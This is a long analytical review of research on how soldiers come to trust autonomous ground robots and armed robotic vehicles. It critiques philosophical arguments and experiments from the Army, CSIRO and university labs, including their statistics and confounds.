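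Software updates break the assumption of a constant failure rate. Mayer expects armies to retrain large numbers of small autonomous systems "with a few keystrokes". An updated robot keeps its hull, its number and perhaps its nickname, but its record comes from the old software. Some of that record may still be relevant if the engineers changed little, but the run count doesn't show how much of it is. The platoon may not even know that anything changed. Bomb-disposal technicians' preference for an old, trusted robot made sense because the robot behaved consistently over time.

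Test runs are not independent when the robots share software. If ten robots each complete the same 30-run course without a failure, but all respond to it in the same way, the evidence is closer to 30 runs than to 300. The upper bound on the failure rate is then nearly 10%, whereas 300 independent runs would put the rate below 1%.

Shared software also changes how much harm a failure can do. Suppose each of ten robots has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If their failures are independent, a commander will practically never lose all ten at once, but if one flaw affects them all, the chance of that is 1%. The average loss is the same, but an attack that could succeed without one robot may not succeed without all ten. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, sees this as a major difference between military AI and military dogs, because a mistake in one networked system can spread to many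 vehicles. Shared software also has an advantage, because if the ten robots train on different ground, what people learn about the software from one applies to the others, which is not true of ten human drivers.

Finally, a robot's errors may not resemble a human's. People generalize from a little experience by assuming that someone who manages a hard task will manage an easier one, so they expect a driver who has crossed a steep wood at night to be able to cross a car park. A learned planner may handle the wood but stop at a painted line, so its successes are weaker evidence of how it will handle untried cases. Its mistakes may also be more informative. Wood argues that an animal errs out of fear or frenzy in a particular moment, whereas an AI system's mistake often points to a larger fault, such as bad training data.

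Experience is still useful. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* proposes asking whether a system is reliable for a given task in the hands of a given user, instead of whether it is reliable in general. A count of past runs can support a narrow claim, such as "this software version is reliable on dry tracks in daylight".

### Roff and Danks on predictability and reasons

If a record of past runs cannot support trust in new conditions, something else has to. Heather Roff and Danks argue that the something else is an understanding of the agent's reasons. Their subject is autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without an operator, so the argument has most force for a wingman that fires and less for one that only drives. As set out by Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, it has four steps:

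1. To trust equipment, soldiers only need it to be predictable and reliable.
2. A weapon that deserves to be called autonomous will not be predictable enough in the complex, changing conditions of war.
3. Soldiers therefore need the deeper trust they have in other people, which comes from understanding values, beliefs and dispositions.
4. The way armies now buy weapons, train with them and deploy them prevents soldiers from developing such trust in a machine.

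They conclude that soldiers currently have no way to trust an autonomous weapon. In the slides for their talk *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they call the two types of trust "thin" and "thick" and describe the paradox that, for near-future weapons, more autonomy means less trust.

The first step seems right for simple equipment. *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (2019) repeats Roff and Danks's example of a car owner who trusts the car to start in the morning without knowing how it works. But people also use their understanding of equipment to predict what it will do somewhere new. An operator who knows that thick walls block radio signals can expect trouble in a building she has never entered. So trust can also rest on understanding reasons that have nothing to do with values, which places it between trust based only on past reliability and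 the trust between comrades.

Whether an autonomous weapon is too unpredictable depends on what a commander needs to predict. Danks told Increment that if he ordered a robot to clear a room of hostile forces, he would not know how it would move through the room or what it would treat as hostile. Not knowing how it would move hardly matters, since a commander doesn't know exactly where her soldiers will step either, but not knowing what it would treat as hostile could get people killed. For a wingman that only drives, she can often accept not knowing the route as long as she can predict that it will arrive without hitting anyone. However, this prediction relies on the run count, whose assumptions fail in the changing conditions that Roff and Danks describe. Their second step therefore holds for new conditions but is too strong for familiar ones.

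The third step is the most disputed, because it requires soldiers to understand the values of something that may have none. Roff and Danks themselves say in their slides that these weapons lack human beliefs and desires. One reply is to read "values" as priorities. The planner that learned to jump ditches, for example, puts far more weight on rollover risk than on time or energy. A supervisor who knows this can predict that in an unfamiliar valley the robot will take a long, level track over a short, steep one, and that it will not avoid mines. Danks said in the interview that trust in a surprising situation requires knowing what the system prioritises. That knowledge won't help the supervisor if the robot has mistaken a snow-filled ditch for flat ground, because the error is then in its map rather than its priorities.

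Wood argues that trust comes from familiarity and does not require understanding in this sense. People trust one another even though human minds are opaque too. A pet's owner often trusts it more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing less about why it behaves as it does. On this view, a soldier should be the robot's "handler", as with a military dog, and learn to sense when the robot is about to go wrong.

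The pet example also shows a weakness in trust based on familiarity. Wood concedes in a footnote that owners are not always good at predicting their animals' behaviour, so familiarity can raise trust without improving calibration. Because familiarity comes from experience, distribution shift and updates can also undo it. Wood's best answer is for handlers to take part in the robot's training, learn what data it was trained on and deliberately try to break it. A handler who has spent a month looking for failures knows more about the robot's limits than one who has watched it succeed for a year, but she has also acquired much of the understanding that Roff and Danks wanted.

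Soldiers may not think about values at all. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, found that US service members' trust in AI partners depended on technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. But he asked about a hypothetical war, and what soldiers base their trust on may differ from what they should base it on. Wood gives an example in which values matter. A drone that reliably destroys vehicles whether or not civilians are nearby may suit a regular army at war, but a peacekeeping force would have good reason not to trust it, even though its hit rate is the same.

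The fourth step describes how armies work now, which could change. Roff and Danks suggest assigning a specialist handler, training with the whole unit, and changing how weapons are developed and bought so that everyone understands them. Mayer describes their handler as a liaison officer who comes to understand and trust the system, then passes that trust on to the rest of the unit. The other soldiers would then rely on a reputation, as bomb-disposal teams did, and might lose their only expert if the handler were shot or reassigned. In *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, Lyons, Clark and colleagues recommend training in realistic scenarios and systems that show users their goals and limits, because machines that take the initiative are hard to verify by ordinary testing.

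### Tool or teammate

*Who to Trust, How and Why* reports that some philosophers think people can only rely on technology, never trust it, because moral considerations do not influence what it does. A robot that drives into a river has failed, but it has not let anyone down as a careless comrade would. If trust means expecting the robot to do what is needed, a soldier can trust a tool, and much of this disagreement is about what the word "trust" means.

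The dispute over the word "teammate" is more practical. In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) argue that collaboration assumes parties of similar status, capable of comparable intentional action. Respect for human dignity and transparency may therefore require distinguishing sharply between real peers and fake ones.

Wood agrees that AI systems are not agents, at least for now, but wants handlers to regard them as collaborators because a soldier who thinks of an unpredictable machine as a tool may use it as carelessly as a hammer. Yet explosives are tools too, and soldiers handle them with great care. Soldiers can learn that a robot is unpredictable without being told that it is a partner. Wood himself worries that close teaming will make handlers reluctant to sacrifice the robot.

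Roff and Danks describe autonomous weapons as more than tools but less than moral agents. That seems a fair description of how such a machine behaves, since it can do something new in a familiar place, but it gives soldiers little guidance on what to do when the machine goes wrong. A platoon might give a human teammate who makes a bad choice another chance, because people can explain themselves and resolve to do better. A robot's apology doesn't change how it will behave on the next run, so the platoon needs to know whether an engineer has found the fault and how many other robots have it.

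## Whether autonomy itself raises or lowers trust

Bomb-disposal operators trusted robots that worked and lost confidence in robots that moved for no reason the operators could find. If performance explains this, the same lesson should hold for a robot that picks its own route. But people might also trust a robot more, or less, simply because it makes its own choices. Testing this requires changing who makes the choices while keeping everything else the same, which is hard.

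### What changes along with autonomy

Suppose a squad exchanges its teleoperated robot for one that drives itself, and the squad's average trust rises from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale. The new robot makes its own choices, but it may also get stuck less often. Its route may be harder to guess, and the former driver no longer has her hands on the controls. As a rough model, the change in trust is a sum:

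$$\Delta T = a + b\,\Delta P + c\,\Delta F + d\,\Delta C.$$

Here $a$ is the effect on trust of the robot itself making the choices. $\Delta P$ is the change in performance, $\Delta F$ the change in how well people can foresee what the robot will do, and $\Delta C$ the change in how much control they have. The weights $b$, $c$ and $d$ give the effect of each change on trust. If better performance added 1.5 points and the loss of control took away 0.5, these two changes would explain the whole rise, and $a$ would be zero. The squad could not tell from its trust ratings alone whether $a$ was zero.

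The model does not allow these effects to depend on one another. A crew might forgive a driver who hits a tree but not a robot that steers itself into one, in which case $b$ would differ between control modes. The model still helps show what each experiment kept constant and what it let vary.

### Changing only what people believe

The most direct way to isolate $a$ is to tell people different things about the same robot. Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues did this in *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, using Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot, in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. They told 16 people that Pepper was acting independently and 17 that a person was controlling it. In fact, an experimenter controlled it in both groups, so it behaved the same way.

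Participants imagined they were checking on a friend's home while the friend was away. Pepper asked for their identification, helped them feed the cat, offered them a Sudoku puzzle and invited them to dance. For the cat's water, they had a bottle of red liquid and a bottle of clear liquid labelled "diluted cleaning solution", and Pepper recommended the clear one. Afterwards, they rated Pepper on four kinds of trust, each out of 7.

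| Measure | Told it was autonomous | Told it was remote-controlled | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed identification | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 | 0.69 |
| Filled the cat's bowl | 13 of 16 | 11 of 17 | 0.44 |
| Played Sudoku | 14 of 16 | 15 of 17 | 1.00 |
| Asked for help with it | 10 of 16 | 13 of 17 | 0.46 |
| Danced | 7 of 16 | 8 of 17 | 1.00 |
| Rated capable | 5.85 | 5.10 | 0.14 |
| Rated ethical | 6.01 | 5.88 | 0.94 |
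| Rated reliable | 5.62 | 5.13 | 0.35 |
| Rated sincere | 6.36 | 5.16 | 0.038 |

A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups did not really differ, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Of the four ratings, only sincerity met that threshold. If the ratings were independent and belief in autonomy had no effect, at least one would still meet it about 19% of the time, because $1 - 0.95^4 \approx 0.19$. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0125, and sincerity does not meet that stricter threshold. Fallahi and colleagues report no correction.

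The groups also differed in other ways. People in the remote-control group happened to be more conscientious, with an average score of 85 against 70 on a personality test. Only they saw the control room and watched a controller come in before each task, adjust the robot and announce that it was ready. Those interruptions could have made Pepper's friendliness seem staged, whatever people believed about its autonomy. Fallahi and colleagues also do not report asking participants whether they believed what they had been told.

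The results that showed no difference are weak too, because the groups were so small. With 13 of 16 people filling the bowl in one group, the difference would have been significant only if no more than 7 of 17 had done so in the other, so the experiment could detect only very large effects on behaviour. Fallahi and colleagues add that people may have gone along with Pepper because participants in short experiments tend to comply. A mistake by Pepper also could not have hurt anyone, since the cat at risk was fictional.

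They conclude that people's existing attitudes to robots may matter more for trust than perceived autonomy, although their correlations support a narrower claim. People with more negative attitudes found Pepper colder and felt less comfortable with it, but their attitudes did not significantly predict any of the four trust ratings.

Framing a robot as a tool or a teammate also made little difference to average trust in a 2022 simulation. In the simulation, 118 students followed a convoy's route through a virtual town, and at each of 24 stops a robot told them whether the scene was safe. For half, the robot's messages cited physical readings, such as an X-ray image of a weapon, to suggest an advanced tool. For the rest, the messages cited signs of people's emotions and intentions, such as agitated speech, to suggest something more like a human partner. Trust depended mainly on whether the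 robot's report matched what the students could see. It was about 4 out of 5 when the robot called a menacing street a threat or a calm one safe, and about 2.5 when its report didn't match the scene.

The framing did affect which students trusted the robot. Among those who read about emotions and intentions, students with more confidence in robots that judge people also tended to trust this robot more (a correlation of 0.42). There was no such link in the other group. An average effect near zero can therefore hide opposite reactions, and a platoon may include people who react either way. However, this robot never chose a route, and the students never learned whether its judgments were right.

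### When autonomy also improves the result

Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*, changed the robot's actual share of control. Twenty-four people used a handle to steer a robotic arm in the next room, trying to follow a point that moved along a curve on their screen. Software blended their input with the robot's:

$$u = \gamma u_r + (1-\gamma)u_h.$$

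Here $u$ is the position commanded to the arm, $u_h$ is the position the person chose, $u_r$ is the position the robot's controller computed, and $\gamma$ is the robot's share of control. Trust was clearly higher when the robot's share was 0.8 than when it was 0.2.

But the robot's controller always chose the correct point on the curve. Subtracting $u_r$ from both sides gives the error in the command:

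$$u - u_r = (1-\gamma)(u_h - u_r).$$

So the error in the command is the person's error multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Raising the robot's share $\gamma$ from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the portion of the person's error that remains in the command from 80% to 20%. More autonomy therefore had to improve tracking, unless people steered much worse when the robot helped. The average tracking error fell from 2.16 to 0.83 centimetres, less than the fourfold drop implied by the formula, perhaps because the arm did not follow its commands perfectly or because people took less care.

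This is a confound, because two possible causes changed together and the experiment can't separate their effects. In terms of the model, Pan and colleagues measured $a + b\,\Delta P$ plus whatever the loss of control contributed. Their main questionnaire asked only how reliable and capable the robot was, and the robot did improve task performance when it had a larger share of control. Trust and tracking error correlated at −0.56, so people who tracked badly tended to trust the robot less, but that figure pools both levels of autonomy and so has the same confound. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that participants may just have been more comfortable with better performance, and they recommend repeating the experiment with a robot that makes mistakes.

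One way to separate the effect of autonomy from that of performance would be to give the controller a path three centimetres away from the curve. Increasing the robot's share of control would then tend to make tracking worse. If trust still rose, autonomy itself would be a plausible cause, and if it fell, performance would be the better explanation. An equivalent test for ground vehicles would compare a good driver with an equally good planner, and a poor driver with an equally poor planner.

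The same problem affects the best-known summary of the field, a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues that pooled results from 11 experiments and 10 papers that reported correlations with trust. Trust had a correlation of 0.34 with robot performance, 0.03 with the robot's other attributes, such as its personality or how human it looked, and 0.09 with characteristics of the human. In the experiments, differences in robot performance shifted trust by 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect but one based on only two studies.

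The Army's published version of Hancock and colleagues' meta-analysis does not support the claim that more autonomy tends to increase trust, although Fallahi and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as evidence for it. Hancock and colleagues count "level of automation" as one of the performance factors, alongside reliability and false alarms, and give no separate figure for it. Their result is good evidence that people trust robots that perform well, but it does not show whether trust depends on whether the robot or a human operator makes the choices.

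The evidence is also mostly self-reported, because nearly all the studies measured trust with a single questionnaire after one interaction. Hancock and colleagues point out that none of the studies required participants to put themselves at a robot's mercy, and call the data "only weakly diagnostic of what warfighters do in the real world".

Fallahi and colleagues also mention a later meta-analysis by Kristin Schaefer and others, which they say found that trust drops when robots carry out essential tasks without human supervision. Even if performance stayed the same in those cases, people might have disliked losing control rather than the robot's autonomy.

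### Handing over the controls

*Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of sharing control between an operator and a robot. Twenty people each took a simulated robot through a disaster site to a victim and back, five times. They could drive it with a joypad or click on a map and let it drive to that point. For ten of them, only the operator could switch between the two modes. For the other ten, the robot could also switch when it was making less progress than its planner expected. Omar, the bomb-disposal technician who did not want a robot to set itself upright unless he told it to, would probably have disliked that robot. In each trial, a puzzle distracted the operator for 30 seconds and noise spoiled the robot's laser readings for another 30, so the operator and the robot each had times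 when they drove badly.

Trust averaged 4.39 out of 5 when only the operator could switch and 4.71 when the robot could too, but the difference was not significant. Between the first trial and the last, trust rose from 4.35 to 4.55 in the first group and from 4.6 to 4.9 in the second. Only the second rise was significant, and Chiou and colleagues suggest that the robot's more active role may have made people more familiar with it. But the rises were similar in size, and the fact that only one was significant does not show that the groups differ. Scores also had little room to rise because they were already near the top of the scale.

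Both groups also relied on the robot to a similar degree, leaving it in autonomous mode nearly 80% of the time. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that people trust a robot less because it can take control. Every operator could take back control by pressing a button, so the experiment does not show what would happen if they could not.

Personality may affect how people feel about handing over control. In the group where only the operator could switch, people who believed more strongly that what happens to them depends on their own efforts trusted the robot less (a correlation of −0.67). The other group showed no such link. Ten people per group is too few to rely on, but Chiou and colleagues expect professional robot operators to hold this belief strongly. If they do, students may be a poor guide to how soldiers will react.

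Handing over control is a weightier decision with real robots, because they can fall over and break. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) covers 16 search-and-rescue missions by a team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The team had come second in an underground search contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Four of the missions were hour-long cave runs, analysed afterwards, in which the operators teleoperated the robots for less than 4% of the time.

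The other twelve formed an experiment. Two expert operators, each with about 100 earlier missions, worked with three or four tracked and legged robots at a test site in Brisbane. The robots had half an hour to find 16 objects, such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin. In the first run on each course, the operator could direct the robots or drive them. In the second, the robots made their own decisions, while the operator watched and confirmed the objects they found.

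The directed robots found 90 of 96 objects, and the undirected ones found 81. Much of the gap came from one pair of runs, in which the undirected robots could not get past a narrow passage and found 7 objects while the directed robots found 14. In the last pair, both teams found all 16. After watching the undirected runs, the operators said they trusted the robots more and would step in less. One recalled that in the past "you just want to take over because you don't trust them".

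The operators had good reason to change their minds. The same operator said the robots' autonomy had improved significantly over the previous six to twelve months, so his trust was following performance. The evidence comes from interviews with two people, at least one of whom was on the team setting up the experiment. Robinson and colleagues always held the directed run first, so the operators already knew the course when they judged the undirected run. Safety observers with an emergency stop also followed every robot, and one operator said he left the worrying to them, which a soldier supervising a robotic wingman may not be able to do.

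One operator also described an earlier cave run, outside the experiment, in which the operators lost confidence in the autonomy, took over manually, and rolled the robots over, damaging them. This is one person's recollection, and nobody knows what the robots would have done if left alone. During an undirected run, however, another operator saw a legged robot walk into long grass and fall, and thought he might have saved it by taking over. The emergency stops do not settle whether intervening helps, since there were two in the directed runs and three in the undirected ones.

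The rollovers suggest a correction to the rule for deciding when to let the robot choose, which compares the robot's failure rate with a human driver's. For a takeover, the comparison should use the failure rate of someone who grabs the joystick halfway through a run, perhaps with a poor view and little idea of how the robot got there. That person may fail much more often than a driver who has been steering from the start.

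Reliance also changed for reasons unrelated to the robots' driving. One operator said that trouble with the robots had put him in a worse mood than the day before and that he felt more of an urge to intervene, though he thought the harder course might also explain the urge. He found watching the undirected robots less stressful than directing them, but more frustrating, because he wanted to jump in and help. When a commander sees an operator reach for the joystick, the operator may not have found anything wrong with the robot's choices.

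### Errors and explanations

The US Army has tested how much a robot's explanations help after it makes a mistake. The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes the third experiment on the Autonomous Squad Member, a small ground robot that works with an infantry squad. Participants watched simulated soldiers and a robot go through a training course. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misinterpreted an event and did the wrong thing. It always explained its actions, and in some trials also displayed the logic behind its decisions.

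People who saw the robot make an error trusted it less than people who never did, however much of its reasoning it displayed. They still rated it less reliable after it stopped making mistakes. Those ratings slowly recovered, but the participants remained less confident in their own assessments of the robot. They also found the unreliable robot less likeable, less intelligent and less safe.

Lower trust after an error may be good calibration, since someone who has seen a robot misread one event in twenty should expect it to misread others. Judging whether people overreacted would require comparing their ratings with the robot's true error rate, and the Army Research Laboratory account gives no figures for either. The robot was autonomous in every trial, so the experiment also does not show whether the same mistake by a remote driver would have reduced trust less. Participants only watched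 the robot, so the experiment could not test how losing control affects trust.

More detailed reasoning did raise trust in one situation, when the robot was collecting or filtering information. The experiment tested whether displaying reasons makes people trust a robot more. Roff and Danks's argument that soldiers need to understand a weapon's reasons concerns what would justify trust in new conditions, so it doesn't predict a larger effect. A clear explanation of a bad plan ought to lower trust. Explanations that led people to expect success on tracks and failure in long grass could improve calibration without changing average trust.

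During one undirected run, one of the Brisbane operators saw a legged robot stay out of an area of large rocks where he thought it would almost certainly have fallen. He put this down to luck. He said he would believe more in the robot's abilities if he knew it could sense the danger, but without an explanation he could not tell whether it would avoid the next pile of rocks.

His colleague was pleasantly surprised. He expected the robots' chosen routes to leave them too little time to cover the course, but they covered it quickly, and his trust rose because the result was good. This suggests that good performance can outweigh surprise, at least for an expert who risks little by being wrong. A soldier walking beside the robot might feel differently about an unexpected turn, even if it worked out well.

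### How much is left for autonomy itself

The Pepper experiment comes closest to measuring $a$ alone, and its only positive result, for sincerity, is doubtful. The best guess is that autonomy itself has little effect on how much people trust a robot in a short, harmless encounter. The experiment was too small to exclude a moderate effect in either direction, and it provides little evidence about longer or more dangerous encounters.

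The evidence that performance affects trust is much stronger than the evidence that autonomy does. Trust fell after visible errors in the Army's simulation, rose as the CSIRO robots improved, and was correlated with performance across the studies that Hancock and colleagues pooled. Operators' trust in a robot that works well therefore seems likely to carry over from remote control to autonomy, because a robot that makes its own choices can still perform well or badly.

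There is less evidence on predictability and control. None of these experiments made a robot harder to predict while keeping its performance the same. Chiou and colleagues let a robot take control, but only from people who could take it back immediately. Their result weakens the general claim that a robot should never act until its operator tells it to. But it does not answer Omar's objection, because none of the tasks in these experiments resembled work beside a bomb.

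A better experiment could use the Hertfordshire deception on a training area. A planner would drive a ground vehicle along a set of routes, some of which would end in a ditch. Half the crews would believe that a soldier in a nearby building was steering the vehicle, and half that it was steering itself. Every crew would see the same routes and failures and have the same stop button, so performance and control would not differ between the groups. The experimenters could then compare how soon each group pressed the button, and how many runs after a failure it took them to stop pressing it.

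## What soldiers did with robotic vehicles in army trials

In 2020, soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, used armed robotic vehicles that could drive themselves. Unlike participants in the experiments on autonomy and trust, they had to hit targets under time pressure. Most crews shot well, but the soldiers did many tasks by hand and gave the robots very low marks for trust. The implications for robotic wingmen depend on whether the soldiers were judging the robots' autonomy or equipment that was still in development.

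### Live fire at Fort Carson

*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes the first phase of the Army's Soldier Operational Experiment. Twelve soldiers from one platoon took part. They commanded the robots from control vehicles, which were armoured fighting vehicles with new displays and all-round cameras. Four soldiers crewed the control vehicles. The other eight were operators, who drove the robots, and gunners, who fired the robots' weapons. All twelve practised in a simulator and then in the field.

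Each of the four robotic-vehicle crews then fought seven engagements with live ammunition. Evaluators scored each engagement out of 100, largely on how fast the crew destroyed its targets, and a crew needed 70 to qualify.

| Crew | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
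| 7 | 0 | 5 | 94 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The crews qualified in 23 of 28 engagements. Crew 7, the least experienced, had four of the five failures and was slow to identify and engage targets.

Operators and gunners also rated the robotic vehicle on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral:

| Rating | Operators | Gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safe | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthy | 1.57 | 3.50 |
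| Autonomous capability | 1.43 | 2.00 |

Every average is below neutral, and the operators' average rating of the autonomy was 1.43, close to the minimum of 1. Their four averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests seven answers. Those seven answers would add up to 10, three points more than if all had been 1. The published standard deviation of 1.13 fits only if all three extra points came from one answer, so six answers were 1 and the other was 4. By the same reasoning, the gunners gave four 1s, a 3 and a 5. That makes 13 answers from eight soldiers, so some of them probably answered twice or changed jobs.

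In the reviews after each exercise, the soldiers said they worried about safety and reliability. The hardware and software were new to them, and when something failed, the system may not have made clear why. They were also wary of the cameras and displays. On a trust scale from 0 to 100, operators rated these 26 and gunners rated them 51. Brewer and colleagues attribute some of this wariness to technical problems with the displays.

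The good shooting is weak evidence about the autonomy, because a crew can do well with a robot it distrusts by driving it manually. The soldiers chose to do many tasks manually and were slow to adopt the new technology, even after what Brewer and colleagues call substantial training. But they may have had a reason other than distrust. The vehicles had a speed limit in autonomous mode for safety, and the score depended on time, so even a soldier who fully trusted the robot's driving might have chosen to drive manually.

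### Faults in the machine or in its choices

Brewer and colleagues suggest that the soldiers may have reacted this way because the technology was at an early stage. An earlier Army programme, Wingman, gives a better idea of what it is like to work with early technology. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2019) describe its first military crews in *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)*. One crew of soldiers and one of Marines spent a week on a range at Fort Benning, Georgia, in October 2018. Each crew rode in one Humvee and controlled a second, which was robotic and armed. An engineer drove the crewed Humvee, which also carried the commander, a scout who marked targets with a laser, and the robot's driver and gunner. The robot's driver could steer it with a gamepad or set waypoints on a map. The gunner aimed and fired its weapon by remote control.

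The robot lost its radio link, screens froze, and the gun misfired. Several times the gun jumped as the gunner switched it to fire. Once it fired at too high an angle, and the crew had to cease fire. On another run, it kept firing after the gunner had released the safety switch. Crew members said losing the link damaged their trust and that the weapon's unreliability made them feel unsafe.

More than half of the technical faults that Schaefer and colleagues listed involved the gun or its range-finding, and none was a bad choice of route. The closest was a robot driver's complaint that the waypoints he set landed in the wrong place. Bomb-disposal technicians made the same complaints about lost links and unexplained movements.

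Some of the gun's unexplained movements were designed into the software. The crews disarmed the weapon after every engagement, as soldiers normally do, but the developers had not expected this. If the gunner then pressed the palm switch on his grip, the gun went into a "surveillance mode" and raised its barrel while the camera stayed level. Switching back moved both the barrel and the camera, and his picture jumped. The gunner saw a loaded weapon move by itself. The engineers have since disabled the mode on the vehicle.

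The same crews asked for more autonomy in aiming. In the simulator, they had used a function that turns the gun towards a target the scout has marked, and both crews wanted it on the real vehicle, where it was not active. Their trust was based partly on a demonstration, because they had not seen the function go wrong under live fire. Still, the request suggests that they did not dislike autonomy in general.

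The crews scored worse with live ammunition. The soldiers scored between 672 and 683 out of 700 in their last three dry runs, but 306 and 563 in their two live-fire runs. The Marines scored 178 and 327. Autonomous driving cannot explain the drop, because a safety rule kept the robot stationary, with wedges at its wheels, while its gun was loaded.

If faulty hardware keeps trust low, people who use the software without the hardware should trust it more. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, ran the Wingman vehicle's own software in a simulator at the US Military Academy at West Point. Twenty-four cadets worked in pairs, one driving the robot and one firing its gun. After 55 minutes, including five minutes of training, their average ratings for readiness, confidence and trust were between 5.3 and 5.8 out of 7. Trust in the weapon's autonomy was lower, averaging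 4.42 for gunners and 4.63 for drivers.

Crews that hit their targets faster tended to trust the weapon's autonomy more (the correlation between time and trust was −0.63). This result is only suggestive, since there were just 12 crews and the reported p-value was 0.06, but it agrees with the civilian evidence that trust follows performance.

The cadets' ratings support the view that the equipment was to blame at Fort Carson, but the comparison is loose. The cadets came from a psychology course rather than a platoon, and they were asked different questions. They also had expert help. In the Army Research Laboratory's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* (2020), Ralph Brewer, a retired master sergeant and one of the researchers, says he played the vehicle commander. The simulator also removed the danger along with the faulty hardware, so cadets didn't have to consider what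 would happen if a gun kept firing.

### Seven minutes to save four

Slowness can discourage reliance even when a robot works as designed. Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues, in *Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment*, measured how much longer autonomous driving took and how much work it saved. The experiment concluded an Army programme that ran from 2004 to 2008. Thirteen soldiers, all tank drivers, sat in the back of a moving Stryker armoured vehicle at Fort Bliss, Texas, and operated a four-wheeled robot along 3.3 kilometres of desert road, twice in each of three control modes.

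In the first mode, the soldier teleoperated the robot throughout. In the second, the robot followed a planned route by itself, and the soldier took over with a joystick at obstacles. In the third, the soldier intervened with a "steerable waypoint", a target point that stayed 20 to 60 metres ahead of the robot and could be swung to either side. The robot chose its own path towards the point.

| Measure | Teleoperation | Autonomy with joystick takeover | Autonomy with steerable waypoint |
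|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the course | 16 min 44 s | 23 min 46 s | 24 min 31 s |
| Share of time the soldier steered | 100% | 53% | 56% |
| Distance from the ideal line at obstacles | 1.21 m | 1.21 m | 2.25 m |

With joystick takeover, the soldier steered for 53% of a journey of nearly 24 minutes, or about 12 and a half minutes. Autonomy therefore saved him about four minutes of steering but made the journey seven minutes longer. The rule for deciding when to let the robot choose includes the saving in attention, which was small here, but omits the extra time, which matters a good deal to anybody under fire.

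The course put the autonomous modes at a disadvantage. Alban and colleagues marked some obstacles with traffic cones too low for the robot's laser to detect, so that soldiers would have to intervene. They also took the "ideal line" from an expert who had teleoperated the robot round the course, which favours anyone who drives the same way. The robot would have needed less help on a long, empty road.

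The soldiers rated teleoperation 9 out of 10, the autonomous driving 7 and the steerable waypoint 4. All 13 said they would use both teleoperation and the autonomous driving in the field. They liked being free to look for roadside bombs, and thought the autonomy would suit convoys and other long journeys. Only four said they would use the steerable waypoint. Soldiers described "fighting the bot", and one condition for using the waypoint was that "I didn't have to sacrifice control".

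Alban and colleagues suggest that a lack of trust may have contributed to the steerable waypoint's poor results, because tank drivers learn to be in direct control of their vehicle at all times. But they did not measure trust, and they also give a simpler explanation. The soldiers had half a day of training instead of the several weeks normal for a new system, and they did not understand how the waypoint worked. When they complained of a "lack of vehicle response", the robot was often working out its own path to the point they had set, so they were right that it was not directly following their steering.

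Soldiers also objected to some of the robot's priorities. They sometimes drive over an obstacle to stay hidden, while the robot would probably go around it and might give away its position. The robot also did not treat water as an obstacle. These doubts were specific and fairly well calibrated, and making the robot faster would not remove them.

### Searching by hand and driving home alone

Soldiers who tested a mine-detecting robot from the Idaho National Laboratory were much more enthusiastic. For *CMMAD Usability Case Study in Support of Countermine and Hazard Sensing*, Walker and Gertman (2010) watched five soldiers and one expert in unexploded ordnance use it for two weeks at an Army test site. The laboratory had put its control software on two ordinary bomb-disposal robots, a PackBot and a Talon, and given each an arm that swept a sensor over the ground. The users could teleoperate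 the robot, with or without software that prevented collisions, or click on a map and let it drive there by itself.

The soldiers all said they trusted the system and wanted the Army to field it. One trusted it "completely". Another trusted it because "it did what I told it to with little assistance", which credits the system with following instructions as much as with working autonomously.

The trials are most useful for showing when soldiers chose to drive the robot themselves. In one test, five soldiers searched three suspicious objects for explosives and could switch modes as they liked. Four preferred to drive by hand throughout the search, even between objects. After the search, four let the robot drive home by itself, and the fifth said later that he had forgotten he could. In a test in a field of inert mines, the robot could scan the ground, classify what it found and steer round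 the mines, so most of the three participants instead set a target and watched. They reported about half the mental effort of driving by hand.

Walker and Gertman conclude that people wanted manual control when the task also required them to think. That seems right for these tests, and it suggests that the bomb technicians' rule, that a robot should not act until told to, is too broad. The soldiers wanted control while they were interpreting sensor readings near a possible bomb, but they did not want to steer an empty robot back to the start.

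The soldiers' endorsement of fielding is weaker than it looks. The laboratory was testing its own product and asked for a yes or no on fielding. All six soldiers said yes, but even if they were a random sample, that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as 39% of soldiers saying no. Bad weather and technical problems cut the minefield test short, and some mine-marking functions did not work. The robot in that test also had no camera and mapped blades of grass as obstacles. One user said of a camera, "I would not run the robot without this". A user can therefore say that he trusts a system and still refuse to use it as it is.

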